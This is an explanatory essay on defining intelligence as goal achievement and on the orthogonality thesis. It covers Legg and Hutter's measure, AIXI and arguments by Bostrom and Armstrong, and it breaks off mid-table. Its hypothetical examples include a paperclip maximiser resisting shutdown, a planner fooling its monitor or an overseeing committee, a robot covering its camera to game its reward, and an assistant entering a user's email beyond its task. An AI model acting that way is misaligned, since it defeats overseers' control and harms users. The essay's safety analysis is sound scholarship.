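# Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and whether a highly capable machine would be moral

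## What it means to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition bears on whether a machine much smarter than any human would also be more just or kind, a question people outside the field often ask. If "smarter" means only better at achieving goals, then whether a smarter machine does good or harm depends on its goals. If it also means having better judgement about which goals are worth pursuing, then a machine that skilfully pursued a cruel or pointless goal would not be very smart.

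An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. The environment is whatever the agent has to deal with. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. Suppose a woman drives across town to fetch medicine for her father. She is the agent, and the roads, the traffic and the pharmacist are part of her environment. Her final goal is for her father to get well. Reaching the pharmacy before it closes and finding somewhere to park are instrumental goals, which she would drop if a neighbour brought the same medicine. If she comes to a closed road and works out another route, she shows intelligence under this definition. A burglar who worked out the same detour to the pharmacy would show just as much intelligence, because the definition doesn't depend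 on whether the goal is good.

### A short history

AI researchers have long thought of intelligence in terms of goals. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, described it as behaviour that suits the ends of a system and adapts to the demands of its environment, within limits of speed and complexity. John McCarthy, who named the field, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes both among some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter identified three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined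 these features into the definition that most later writers quote: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The survey is weaker evidence of agreement than its size suggests. In *Universal Intelligence*, their long paper defending the definition, Legg and Hutter (2007) derive it from ten statements by psychologists, which they chose because they thought all ten took a similar perspective. Many entries in the full collection mention reasoning, understanding or learning but no goal. Legg and Hutter reply that all of these help an agent succeed, but that is their interpretation of the other definitions. They also concede that no definition is objectively correct, and claim only that some are more concise, precise and general than others.

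The definition spread anyway. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, adopts it as a working definition but calls it "a bit vague". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, uses a close variant in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Recent theoretical work still starts from Legg and Hutter's definition or tries to fit it into a broader one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adopts their measure as a way to compare human and machine decisions. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes intelligence as the production of new examples of a concept from given ones, and derives Legg and Hutter's version as the special case in which the examples are stretches of behaviour that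 earn as much reward as possible.

### Rival definitions

Psychologists have more often defined intelligence by listing abilities. A statement that Linda Gottfredson published in 1997 with 52 expert signatories describes it as a very general capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. Louis Thurstone counted seven primary mental abilities, and J. P. Guilford counted 120, later 150. Legg and Hutter answer that such abilities let people succeed across many situations, so their own definition already includes them. They prefer not to name specific abilities because a machine might succeed using ones that people lack.

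The psychologists in Legg and Hutter's collection disagree about whether intelligence includes moral qualities. Alfred Binet, who built the first modern intelligence test, put judgement or "good sense" at the centre of intelligence. George Stoddard counted "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity. Cyril Burt described intelligence as "intellectual and not emotional or moral".

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles for testing AI systems, departs from Legg and Hutter in another direction. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the outset, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was. He treats skill as the output of intelligence, so if one chess player needs a million games to reach a certain standard and another needs a few hundred,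 the second is far more intelligent on his account. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of human-level AI, says this separates him from the other schools, which all treat intelligence as an amount of performance. The same paper warns that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure only a knack for those puzzles. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also defines intelligence by learning efficiency rather than results, and traces the idea to Herbert Woodrow's phrase "the capacity to acquire capacity".

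Chollet's definition of intelligence is closer to Legg and Hutter's than it seems, because an agent on Legg and Hutter's measure starts out ignorant of its environment and earns more reward if it learns faster. The difference hardly matters for the moral question. A person can learn surgery or lock-picking efficiently, and Chollet's definition measures how efficiently they learn, regardless of the skill's moral value.

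The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His term describes a level that a mind might reach, measured against humans, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that makes no reference to any species.

### The measure, term by term

Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula. In their setup, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that signals how good the agent's present situation is, and the agent responds each time with an action. In their example, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" wins half the time and "none" and "two" each win a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins,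 another guess may be better, and an intelligent player will notice this after some rounds and switch.

The score of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

In the formula, π stands for the agent, represented only as a rule that turns the history so far into a next action or into probabilities for each possible action. How the rule works internally makes no difference. The symbol μ stands for one environment, represented as a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next observation and reward.

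V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter require each environment to give no more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1. Without a cap, which of two agents is better can depend on how much early reward counts against late reward. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second has 36, but by turn 1,000 the second is ahead, by 936 to roughly 900. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by means of reward, the researcher usually picks a discount rate to weigh early reward against late. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure that didn't depend on such a choice, and with the cap each environment has a schedule of rewards built in, so nobody has to pick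 a rate.

E is the set of all computable environments, those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. A coin toss is in the set because a program can calculate the odds, even though it cannot predict the result. No computer could run an exact test in an environment outside the set, and some of those environments do not have a finite description. Legg and Hutter point out that no known law of physics requires an uncomputable environment.

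K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, but a long random string usually has no such short program, so its complexity is high. The environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit of program length halves it.

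Some such weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests implicitly use the same principle. A sensible person continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although there is a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, and the weighting makes success in those environments count for more.

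A toy case with only three environments shows the arithmetic.

| Environment | K | Weight | Reward of agent A | Added to A's score | Reward of agent B | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Sum | | | 2.0 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.30 |

The two agents collect the same reward, 2.0, but A ranks higher because it does better in the simplest environment, which counts double.

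The full measure sums performance over infinitely many environments, and breadth counts much more than depth. Legg and Hutter consider Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess. Chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so its score is very low. A crude learning program that only keeps statistics on which actions tend to bring reward after each observation would score higher. They do not know how a human would score, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

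AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, ranks highest on this scale. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the notice of Legg's doctoral defence, describes it as combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with the theory of sequential decisions. AIXI weighs every computable environment that fits its experience so far and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could do this, because no program can calculate K in general. For the same reason, the formula is a definition rather than a usable test, though researchers can approximate it.

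### Where the goal sits

In the formula, the goal is represented by the rewards in V, which come from the environment. No term represents what the agent wants. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent but decided against it, because each agent would then have a single goal and they wanted to test flexibility. They also could not rely on explaining the goal in words, since that fails even with dogs and cats, whereas rewards work with both animals and with machines. In a narrow sense, the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but in a broader sense it is whatever the environment rewards.

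Legg and Hutter admit that treating the goal system as part of the environment is a simplification. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they had already written that the most accurate framework would have three parts, including a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. People have something like this inside their bodies, as when a hot stove causes pain. But if an agent had full control of its own rewards, the measure would be meaningless, because the perfect strategy would be to give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They therefore made the goal system part of the environment.

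The measure therefore does not account for whether a goal is good or bad. An environment that rewards curing a disease has the same weight as one that rewards spreading it if their shortest programs are equally long. Two further consequences can be inferred from the formula, though Legg and Hutter do not draw them.

An agent that refuses to earn reward by doing harm scores lower than an otherwise identical agent that does not refuse. Suppose that in environment 3 of the table, only an agent that hurts somebody gets a reward. Agent A does so and earns its 0.8. Agent C behaves exactly like A everywhere else but refuses in environment 3 and earns nothing there, so it scores 0.25 against A's 0.35. C would get the same score if it had failed to find out how to earn the reward, so this measure does not distinguish refusing to do harm from lacking the ability to earn the reward.

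Avoiding harm lowers an agent's score only where doing harm would help it achieve its goals. In an environment with alert neighbours and a working police force, the gentle agent may well do better. How often this happens in the real world is an empirical question that no definition can settle. But an agent that is free to do harm can always copy the gentle agent wherever gentleness works better, so a rule against harm can lower the highest attainable score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

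The other consequence is that an agent fixed on one private goal can score low however skilled it is. A machine that cares only about folding paper cranes would ignore any reward that does not come from folding. Almost every environment rewards something else, so the machine would score low even if it folded brilliantly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the extreme case, an agent that tries to make its reward as small as possible. A perfect minimiser gets the lowest possible score, but it needs as much skill as an agent with the highest score, because replacing every reward r by 1 − r would turn it into a perfect maximiser.

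The crane-folder can escape its low score by earning the other rewards as a means to folding cranes. A man who cares only about sailing may still do good office work because the salary pays for his boat. Likewise, a crane-folding machine might do well on all its developers' tests if doing well gets it paper. Burt noted that psychologists who test a child try to rule out the effects of zeal and interest. Legg and Hutter's score does not correct for these effects, so it measures skill combined with a readiness to apply it to whatever brings reward.

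### The looser reading

Most moral arguments about AI rest on a looser definition than the formula, in which intelligence is the ability to get what one wants oneself. The psychologist Robert Sternberg described human intelligence as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain", such as good grades or a career as an actress. James Albus, an engineer whose definition is in Legg and Hutter's collection, tied success to subgoals that support the system's own "ultimate goal". Russell's variant also refers to a machine's own objectives. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) quote Legg and Hutter's sentence, call the idea the "optimization power" concept of intelligence, and write of a machine that reshapes the world "according to its preferences". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm argue that if a machine becomes too powerful to stop, and its goals differ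 from ours, the result could be disastrous. Their argument needs the looser definition too, because goals that differ from ours have to be the machine's own.

Both consequences change on the looser reading. The crane-folder may count as extremely intelligent if it is good at acquiring paper mills and dealing with people who object. Agent C's refusal doesn't count against its intelligence as long as avoiding harm is one of its final goals, because refusing achieves that goal. A scrupulous agent can therefore be as intelligent as a ruthless one. The looser reading is a fairer starting point for the moral question than the formula, because it is neutral between good and bad goals, while the formula puts any agent with its own commitments at a disadvantage.

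Judging agents by how well they achieve their own goals provides no common scale of intelligence. An agent that wants only to stay where it is will nearly always succeed, but nobody would call it highly intelligent for that. Comparing agents with different final goals also requires some account of how hard the goals are, or of how many kinds of circumstances each agent can cope with while pursuing them. Ben Goertzel's definition, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", suggests such an account but does not supply one. A writer discussing machines with goals of their own therefore cannot claim the precision of Legg and Hutter's formula, even when quoting their verbal definition.

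Neither the strict nor the loose reading ranks goals. This allows for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. It also prompts an objection from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who hold that such arguments use "intelligence" in two senses.

### Does the definition confuse intelligence with power?

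If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it seems it should include money, physical strength and influential friends, since these also help people achieve goals. A large inheritance, for example, would help almost anyone achieve most goals, but it wouldn't make them more intelligent.

The formal measure separates intelligence from wealth and physical strength. The agent in the formula is only a rule for choosing actions based on the history so far. Its possessions and body are part of the environment, since strong arms affect what happens after the agent has sent the instruction to lift. The measure compares agents across the same set of environments, and whoever takes the agent's place is rich in some and poor in others. No agent brings its own wealth, so wealth cannot explain why one scores higher than another.

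This answer does not cover computing power. A faster machine with more memory can carry out a better rule, and Legg and Hutter credit the agent with the whole result. They would call a machine intelligent even if it worked from an absurdly large table of ready-made answers, as long as it performed well. Other definitions in their survey mention limits. Ray Kurzweil's refers to the optimal use of limited resources, including time, and Pei Wang's to adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter consider such clauses either superfluous, because real machines face limits anyway, or wrong. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. The example is persuasive on that point, but under their measure a developer can still make a machine somewhat more intelligent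 by buying better hardware.

The answer works less well for the looser reading, and for the one-sentence definition quoted alone, because neither distinguishes an agent from its possessions. A careful user has to add that the comparison is between agents in equal circumstances. This is easy to forget with a phrase like "optimization power", and the omission matters in moral arguments. How much harm a machine could do depends on its power, and a claim about how quickly intelligence leads to power needs its own support.

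### Does the score depend on the yardstick?

A more technical objection is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the reference machine that runs it, just as the length of a recipe depends on what the cook already knows. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translating program, so changing the machine alters K by at most a constant number of bits. This is harmless for many purposes, but even a small constant can change how agents rank. If environment 1 in the earlier table needed one bit more on another reference machine and environment 2 one bit less, they would swap weights. A would then score 0.30 and B 0.35, reversing their ranking even though neither agent had changed.

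Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of reference machine can matter, using a version of the measure with discounted rewards and a somewhat larger set of environments. Their example is an environment in which the first action of AIXI, the supposedly optimal agent, leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. This environment is computable, and one can choose a reference machine that gives it nearly all the weight. AIXI then scores close to 0, and every agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. A related construction permanently punishes any departure from a chosen policy, so that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Hutter helped invent both the measure and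 AIXI, which makes this conclusion somewhat more credible.

Defenders reply that these machines are contrived and that a plain one would give sensible results. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the measure depends on the choice of machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Legg and Joel Veness later tested this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), using random programs from a very simple universal computer as environments. The results were sensible and stayed qualitatively the same under small modifications of the machine. They took it as a hopeful sign that the first reference machine they tried gave such results, but granted that they had tried no others and had only one data point.

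Nobody has yet given a general definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they report that the one serious attempt to identify natural ones, by Markus Müller, failed for mathematical reasons. One could accept only machines that need just a short program to translate to and from some standard machine. That would limit the distortion an unnatural machine could cause, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

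This is a real weakness for practical comparisons between agents, but it matters less for the moral question. Whichever reference machine is used, reward still comes from the environment, and the formula has no term for whether the reward is worth having. Someone could choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to environments that reward kindness. By Leike and Hutter's result, a kind agent would then score near the top, but the preference for kindness would have come from the person who chose the machine.

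## The argument that a highly capable agent could have almost any goal

The goal-achievement definition does not rank goals, and many researchers who worry about advanced AI have built an argument on that fact. In short form it runs:

1. Intelligence is skill at achieving goals.
2. The same skill can serve more or less any goal.
3. So an agent's intelligence does not settle what its goals are.
4. So whether a highly capable agent acts morally depends on its goals and not on its capability.

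Only the opening line is a definition. The claim that the same skill can serve any goal is about which machines could exist, and no definition can establish that. For example, one can define physical strength as the ability to lift heavy things without mentioning food, yet nobody becomes very strong without eating a lot. Similarly, a definition of intelligence might not favor any goal, yet every workable way of building a very intelligent machine might also give it certain goals. If the claim about possible machines is true, intelligence does not determine an agent's goals. The conclusion about morality also requires assuming that acting morally is a matter of having the right goals.

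### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the claim about possible machines the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and he pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis, final goals on the other, and a possible agent at almost every point. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

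His main reason is that an agent can search for good plans in the service of any goal. The standard formula for a rational choice shows why this is plausible:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here a is an action the agent could take and o is a possible outcome. P is the probability the agent assigns to that outcome if it takes the action, and U, the utility function, is a number that represents how much the agent wants the outcome. The agent multiplies P by U for each outcome, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. All of its knowledge is in P, and all of its goals are in U. Suppose a machine that runs a factory predicts that a shipment of steel could make either two million paperclips or enough scalpels for a thousand operations. It needs both predictions whether it wants paperclips or operations, and its goal changes only how it compares the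 two outcomes.

The formula illustrates the thesis but can't prove it, because decision theorists assume from the start that knowledge and values are separate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points this out and rejects the assumption. Stuart Armstrong makes a similar observation in *General Purpose Intelligence*, the fullest defence of the thesis. If engineers build a machine that follows the formula, the thesis is trivially true of it, since they could replace one utility function with another. But neural networks and human brains have no separate part that holds the utility function, so a defender has to find another argument that the thesis applies to them.

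The usual example of a capable agent with a pointless goal is the paperclip maximiser, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces to a paper that Bostrom published in 2003. In the version in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024), a paperclip company where everyone thinks paperclips are a good thing builds a machine to automate its business. The machine prefers whichever future contains the most paperclips. It would have a use for all the metal and energy it could get, and a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though it would not hate anybody.

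A modest goal might not be much safer. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check the count again and again, as long as it had no better use for those resources. Good behaviour so far would not prove much either. A machine that wanted only to calculate decimals of pi might cooperate with people while that produced the most decimals, and destroy them when it expected that to produce more.

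Bostrom thinks this argument can seem far-fetched partly because people imagine other minds as versions of their own. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a creature with an entirely different evolutionary history would share a human man's tastes. An alien would probably care about food, injury or its young because it had evolved, but a machine need not care about any of these.

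### Hume's view of motivation and Parfit's Tuesdays

The thesis resembles David Hume's older claim that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. He thought someone could prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on the finger without making any mistake of reason. If Hume was right, a clever agent could learn every moral truth and still have no motive to act on any of them.

Bostrom welcomes this support but doesn't rely on it. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. It might also be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs, or have a design so alien that it contained nothing like a human belief or desire. The thesis could be true in any of these cases. Armstrong likewise calls the thesis narrower than Hume's claim about reason and morality, because "intelligence"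 and "final goals" are less loaded terms.

Derek Parfit, unlike Hume, thought that some desires are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. The man could still be very good at predicting and planning, for example at scheduling all his dental appointments for Tuesdays. That skill is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if every fully rational agent would understand moral truths and act on them, a machine could be very good at planning and lack whatever else full rationality requires.

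This defence limits the thesis to instrumental intelligence, so it leaves open whether a machine with general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, would keep a pointless goal. Bostrom accepts the limit because he wants to predict what machines will do, and a machine that fails a philosopher's test of rationality can still be very powerful.

### What someone who denies the thesis has to believe

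Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use. No agent could act on a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check what it was. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which will pursue any reward that someone connects to it. AIXI could never exist, but Armstrong asks what would happen if an agent like it tried to design the best real machine for achieving its goal. He argues that the result would be a highly intelligent machine with that goal, and that this machine could exist. But his argument shows only that some real machine would be the best at pursuing the goal, and the best might still be mediocre.

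His larger argument asks what a person who denies the thesis has to believe. That person must hold that there is some goal that no capable real-world machine could have. According to Armstrong, it follows that:

- a designer with unlimited intelligence and time would fail to build a capable machine with that goal;
- a human society would also fail, even with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years to try;
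- no society of humans or aliens could achieve the goal itself, however much it wanted to;
- no programme of training and no evolutionary pressure could produce a capable agent with that goal.

Armstrong says that all of these follow from the original denial, so the list shows how much the denial implies but adds no independent evidence. The claim about human societies is, as he says, especially hard to believe. Societies have spent generations building pyramids and cathedrals, and it would be odd if none could organise itself around making paperclips.

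Armstrong answers the objection that a society would make paperclips only as a means to something else, such as money. A person with a gun to their head will often carry out bizarre orders in minute detail, and employees do the same for a salary. Some write long, emotional press releases that they don't agree with, and some have organised the logistics of genocide. Neither the gun nor the salary changes how intelligent the person is. Armstrong then combines the roles of giving and following orders in one machine. It has a capable planner that cares only about its own survival or pay, and a simple monitor that measures progress towards the goal, for example by counting paperclips, and rewards or punishes the planner. The machine as a whole pursues paperclips with all of the planner's skill.

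The monitor is the weak point, because a planner that wants its reward has no reason to make paperclips if it can more easily fool the monitor that counts them. For superintelligent machines, Armstrong replaces the simple monitor with a large committee of human-level AIs, but he grants that this fails if the machine is so much more capable than they are that it can trick any such committee. The argument is therefore more convincing for machines of human or moderately superhuman ability than for the most powerful ones.

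Armstrong also argues from what he calls an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a human-level machine whose goal is to make paperclips. That machine could ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the best. Together the two would amount to a superintelligence with the same goal, so if no superintelligence could have that goal, nobody could build an Oracle either. The human-level machine might not think of every option, but this doesn't seem a serious limit, because it could also ask the Oracle which ones it had missed.

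The thesis could fail in a weaker or a stronger way. Armstrong calls the weaker failure "incompleteness", where people could never build a superintelligence with certain large categories of goals. He calls the stronger one "convergence", where every superintelligence people build would end up with one of a few goals. He thinks convergence very unlikely because designers would resist it. If a group with immoral goals suspected that its machine would become moral, the group would do everything it could to prevent this, and convergence requires all such efforts to fail. He admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness. He also asks why, if machines miss the goals their designers intend, they should all miss in the same direction.

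### Would a strange goal be a handicap?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the reference site Arbital, defends a strong form of the thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent can have a given goal with no special difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. On this view, a paperclip maximiser need not be less capable than a machine with more sensible goals. Suppose an alien credibly offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they made. They would not find it especially hard to work out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would still remember to eat and do any research that led to better factories. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, so Yudkowsky concludes that it could answer them just as well.

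The strong form doesn't imply that an agent could achieve every goal, since nobody could make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, however much the alien paid. Nor does it cover every design, since some kinds of agent can only care about their own reward signal. But Yudkowsky means it as a claim that could turn out false, for instance if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because of a blind spot that also made it worse at planning.

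*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from 2026, argues that a strange goal, such as making paperclips, puts a machine at a disadvantage, because the machine has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. Rivals that seek only more intelligence wouldn't have to do this, so they might win a long competition. The essay doesn't estimate the size of the disadvantage, and a machine that cared about human beings would have it too, because "human being" is no more a term of basic physics than "paperclip" is. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect kinder machines, as its author accepts. Yudkowsky reports a related worry from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who gives some significant probability to the idea that only certain goals, perhaps not including human-friendly ones, could stay stable in a powerful machine.

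Whether a goal is a handicap can also depend on the agent's environment. Bostrom points out that an agent may have a reason to change its goals if potential partners can see them and don't trust them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore distinguishes two claims. The stronger claim is that in any given environment, almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. The weaker claim is that for almost any combination of goal and intelligence level, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. Cases like Bostrom's count against the stronger claim but not the weaker one.

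Even if Yudkowsky is right about the alien's offer, his argument shows only that planning for paperclips is no harder than planning for other things. It doesn't show how hard it would be to make a machine want paperclips.

### Possible, easy and likely

People often confuse three claims: that a highly capable agent with a harmful or pointless goal is possible, that someone could build it as easily as a moral one, and that someone is likely to build it. By comparison, a house without a door is possible and would be slightly easier to build than an ordinary house, but hardly any exist because nobody wants one.

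Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments are mostly about possibility. In a footnote, Bostrom says that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but that it might still be hard to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. He does claim that a machine that valued only the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that valued human welfare. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down, since the pi goal is much simpler. It's less clear if the machine gets its goals from training, because a goal that takes few words to state may still be hard to instil.

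The name "orthogonality thesis" makes it easy to mistake a claim about what is possible for one about what is likely. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, so a reader could take the thesis to say that we can infer nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence. Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals is open to the same misreading. It could mean that few combinations of high intelligence and a final goal are impossible, or that a highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another. His arguments support only the first claim.

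That claim could be true even if intelligence and benevolence were strongly linked in practice. Suppose 99 of every 100 superintelligences people built were benevolent, because nearly all developers wanted this and knew how to achieve it. If the other one wanted only paperclips, it would still be an example of the kind of agent that is possible under the thesis.

Some people who expect a disaster argue that a machine's goals will almost certainly be incompatible with human survival, because only a tiny part of the enormous range of possible goals is compatible with it. This would follow if developers picked goals at random, but they choose the data and the rewards, and they can discard systems that behave badly. Builders can build houses even though most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses. The argument therefore needs evidence that developers' methods for shaping goals are much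 less reliable than builders' methods.

Defenders reply that the thesis is only about which agents are possible, and that it's aimed at people who think a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be moral. Armstrong names some of them, including A. Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect one another's freedom and well-being. For AI developers, Armstrong says, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes only that if most possible final goals would lead an agent to seek power, developers shouldn't be extremely confident before releasing a system that it will be an exception. *Informal Safety Guarantees* says we shouldn't expect something to be built just because it's possible, and argues separately that training could produce dangerous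 goals.

So the critics are right that the thesis doesn't show that disaster is likely, and its careful defenders agree. But it does mean that nobody can assume a machine will be moral just because it is intelligent. How likely machines are to be harmful depends largely on how they get their goals.

### How machines get their goals

Developers can write a goal into a program. For instance, chess engineers may write a rule for scoring positions, and the program then searches for moves that lead to high scores. Bostrom notes that if designers are good at this, we can predict something about a machine from who builds it and what they want. But Armstrong warns that programmers often put in exactly the goals they intended and later realise they wanted something else.

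Most current AI systems get whatever goals they have through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that the network's outputs score better. The developers choose how to score the outputs, but several different goals may lead to equally high scores. If developers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt, the robot's goal may become a clean floor or a camera image that shows no dirt. It will behave the same way with either goal until it finds out it can cover the lens. Developers therefore can't be sure what a machine's goals are just from knowing what they rewarded.

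A machine could also inherit goals from a person. Bostrom considers a detailed digital copy of a human brain. The copy might keep the person's motives even after someone enhanced its intelligence, although the copying or the enhancement could corrupt those motives.

Whatever its final goals are, an agent will adopt other goals as means to them, so a machine can do harm without having a harmful final goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes the standard account, in which certain intermediate goals are useful to capable agents with a wide range of final goals. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and his examples are survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For language models, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* distinguishes the goal a user sets from the goals the model develops while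 pursuing it. For example, an assistant asked to find a cheap flight might adopt the goal of getting into the user's email, where there may be a discount code.

An instrumental goal may also become a final one. Armstrong suggests that if the planner in his combined machine were anything like a human, it would soon make the imposed goal its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors.

### Is morality a matter of goals?

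The argument's conclusion assumes that an agent with the right goals will act morally. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can easily accept this because they think a moral agent is one that aims at the best results. The assumption fits other moral traditions less well. On duty-based views, some acts are wrong even if they lead to better results, so a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. On virtue-based views, morality is mainly about character traits such as honesty and kindness.

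Writing a duty as a goal takes some care. Suppose an agent's goal is for people to tell as few lies as possible, and each lie counts as −10. If one lie would prevent two lies by other people, lying scores −10 and refusing scores −20, so the agent lies. If the goal were instead "that I tell as few lies as possible", the agent would still lie today to avoid telling two lies tomorrow. The agent's goal has to be, at every moment, "that I don't lie now". With that goal, lying now scores −10 and refusing scores 0.

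Risk makes this harder. If the penalty for killing someone is finite, a large enough benefit would outweigh it, which a strict duty does not allow. But if the penalty is infinite, the agent couldn't drive to work, since every journey carries a small chance of killing someone. A designer could instead forbid any plan whose risk of death is above some limit and let the agent pursue its goals within that rule.

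A rule of this kind isn't a goal in Armstrong's sense. For him, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, like a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances. An agent that never lies needn't steer the world towards any particular outcome, since telling the truth leads to different results in different situations. Bostrom uses the word more broadly. His examples of final goals include honouring one's earlier commitments and becoming an agent motivated by compassion, which are close to a duty and a virtue.

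The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* objects to the idea that rational people have final goals at all. It argues that they instead take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, that have their own standards of excellence. A good mathematician promotes mathematics by doing excellent mathematics, which leads to more of it, and a kind person promotes kindness in the same way, by being kind. A kind person would refuse to commit a cruelty today for the sake of more kindness later, but an agent that wanted to maximise the total amount of kindness in the world might do it.

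Yet The Gradient also gives a formula for such a person, the sum of two utility functions. One measures how kind the present act is, and the other how kind the person's future acts are likely to be. Each function has a maximum, which is lower for future acts. For example, the present act might earn at most 10 points and future acts at most 3.

| Option | Present act | Future acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
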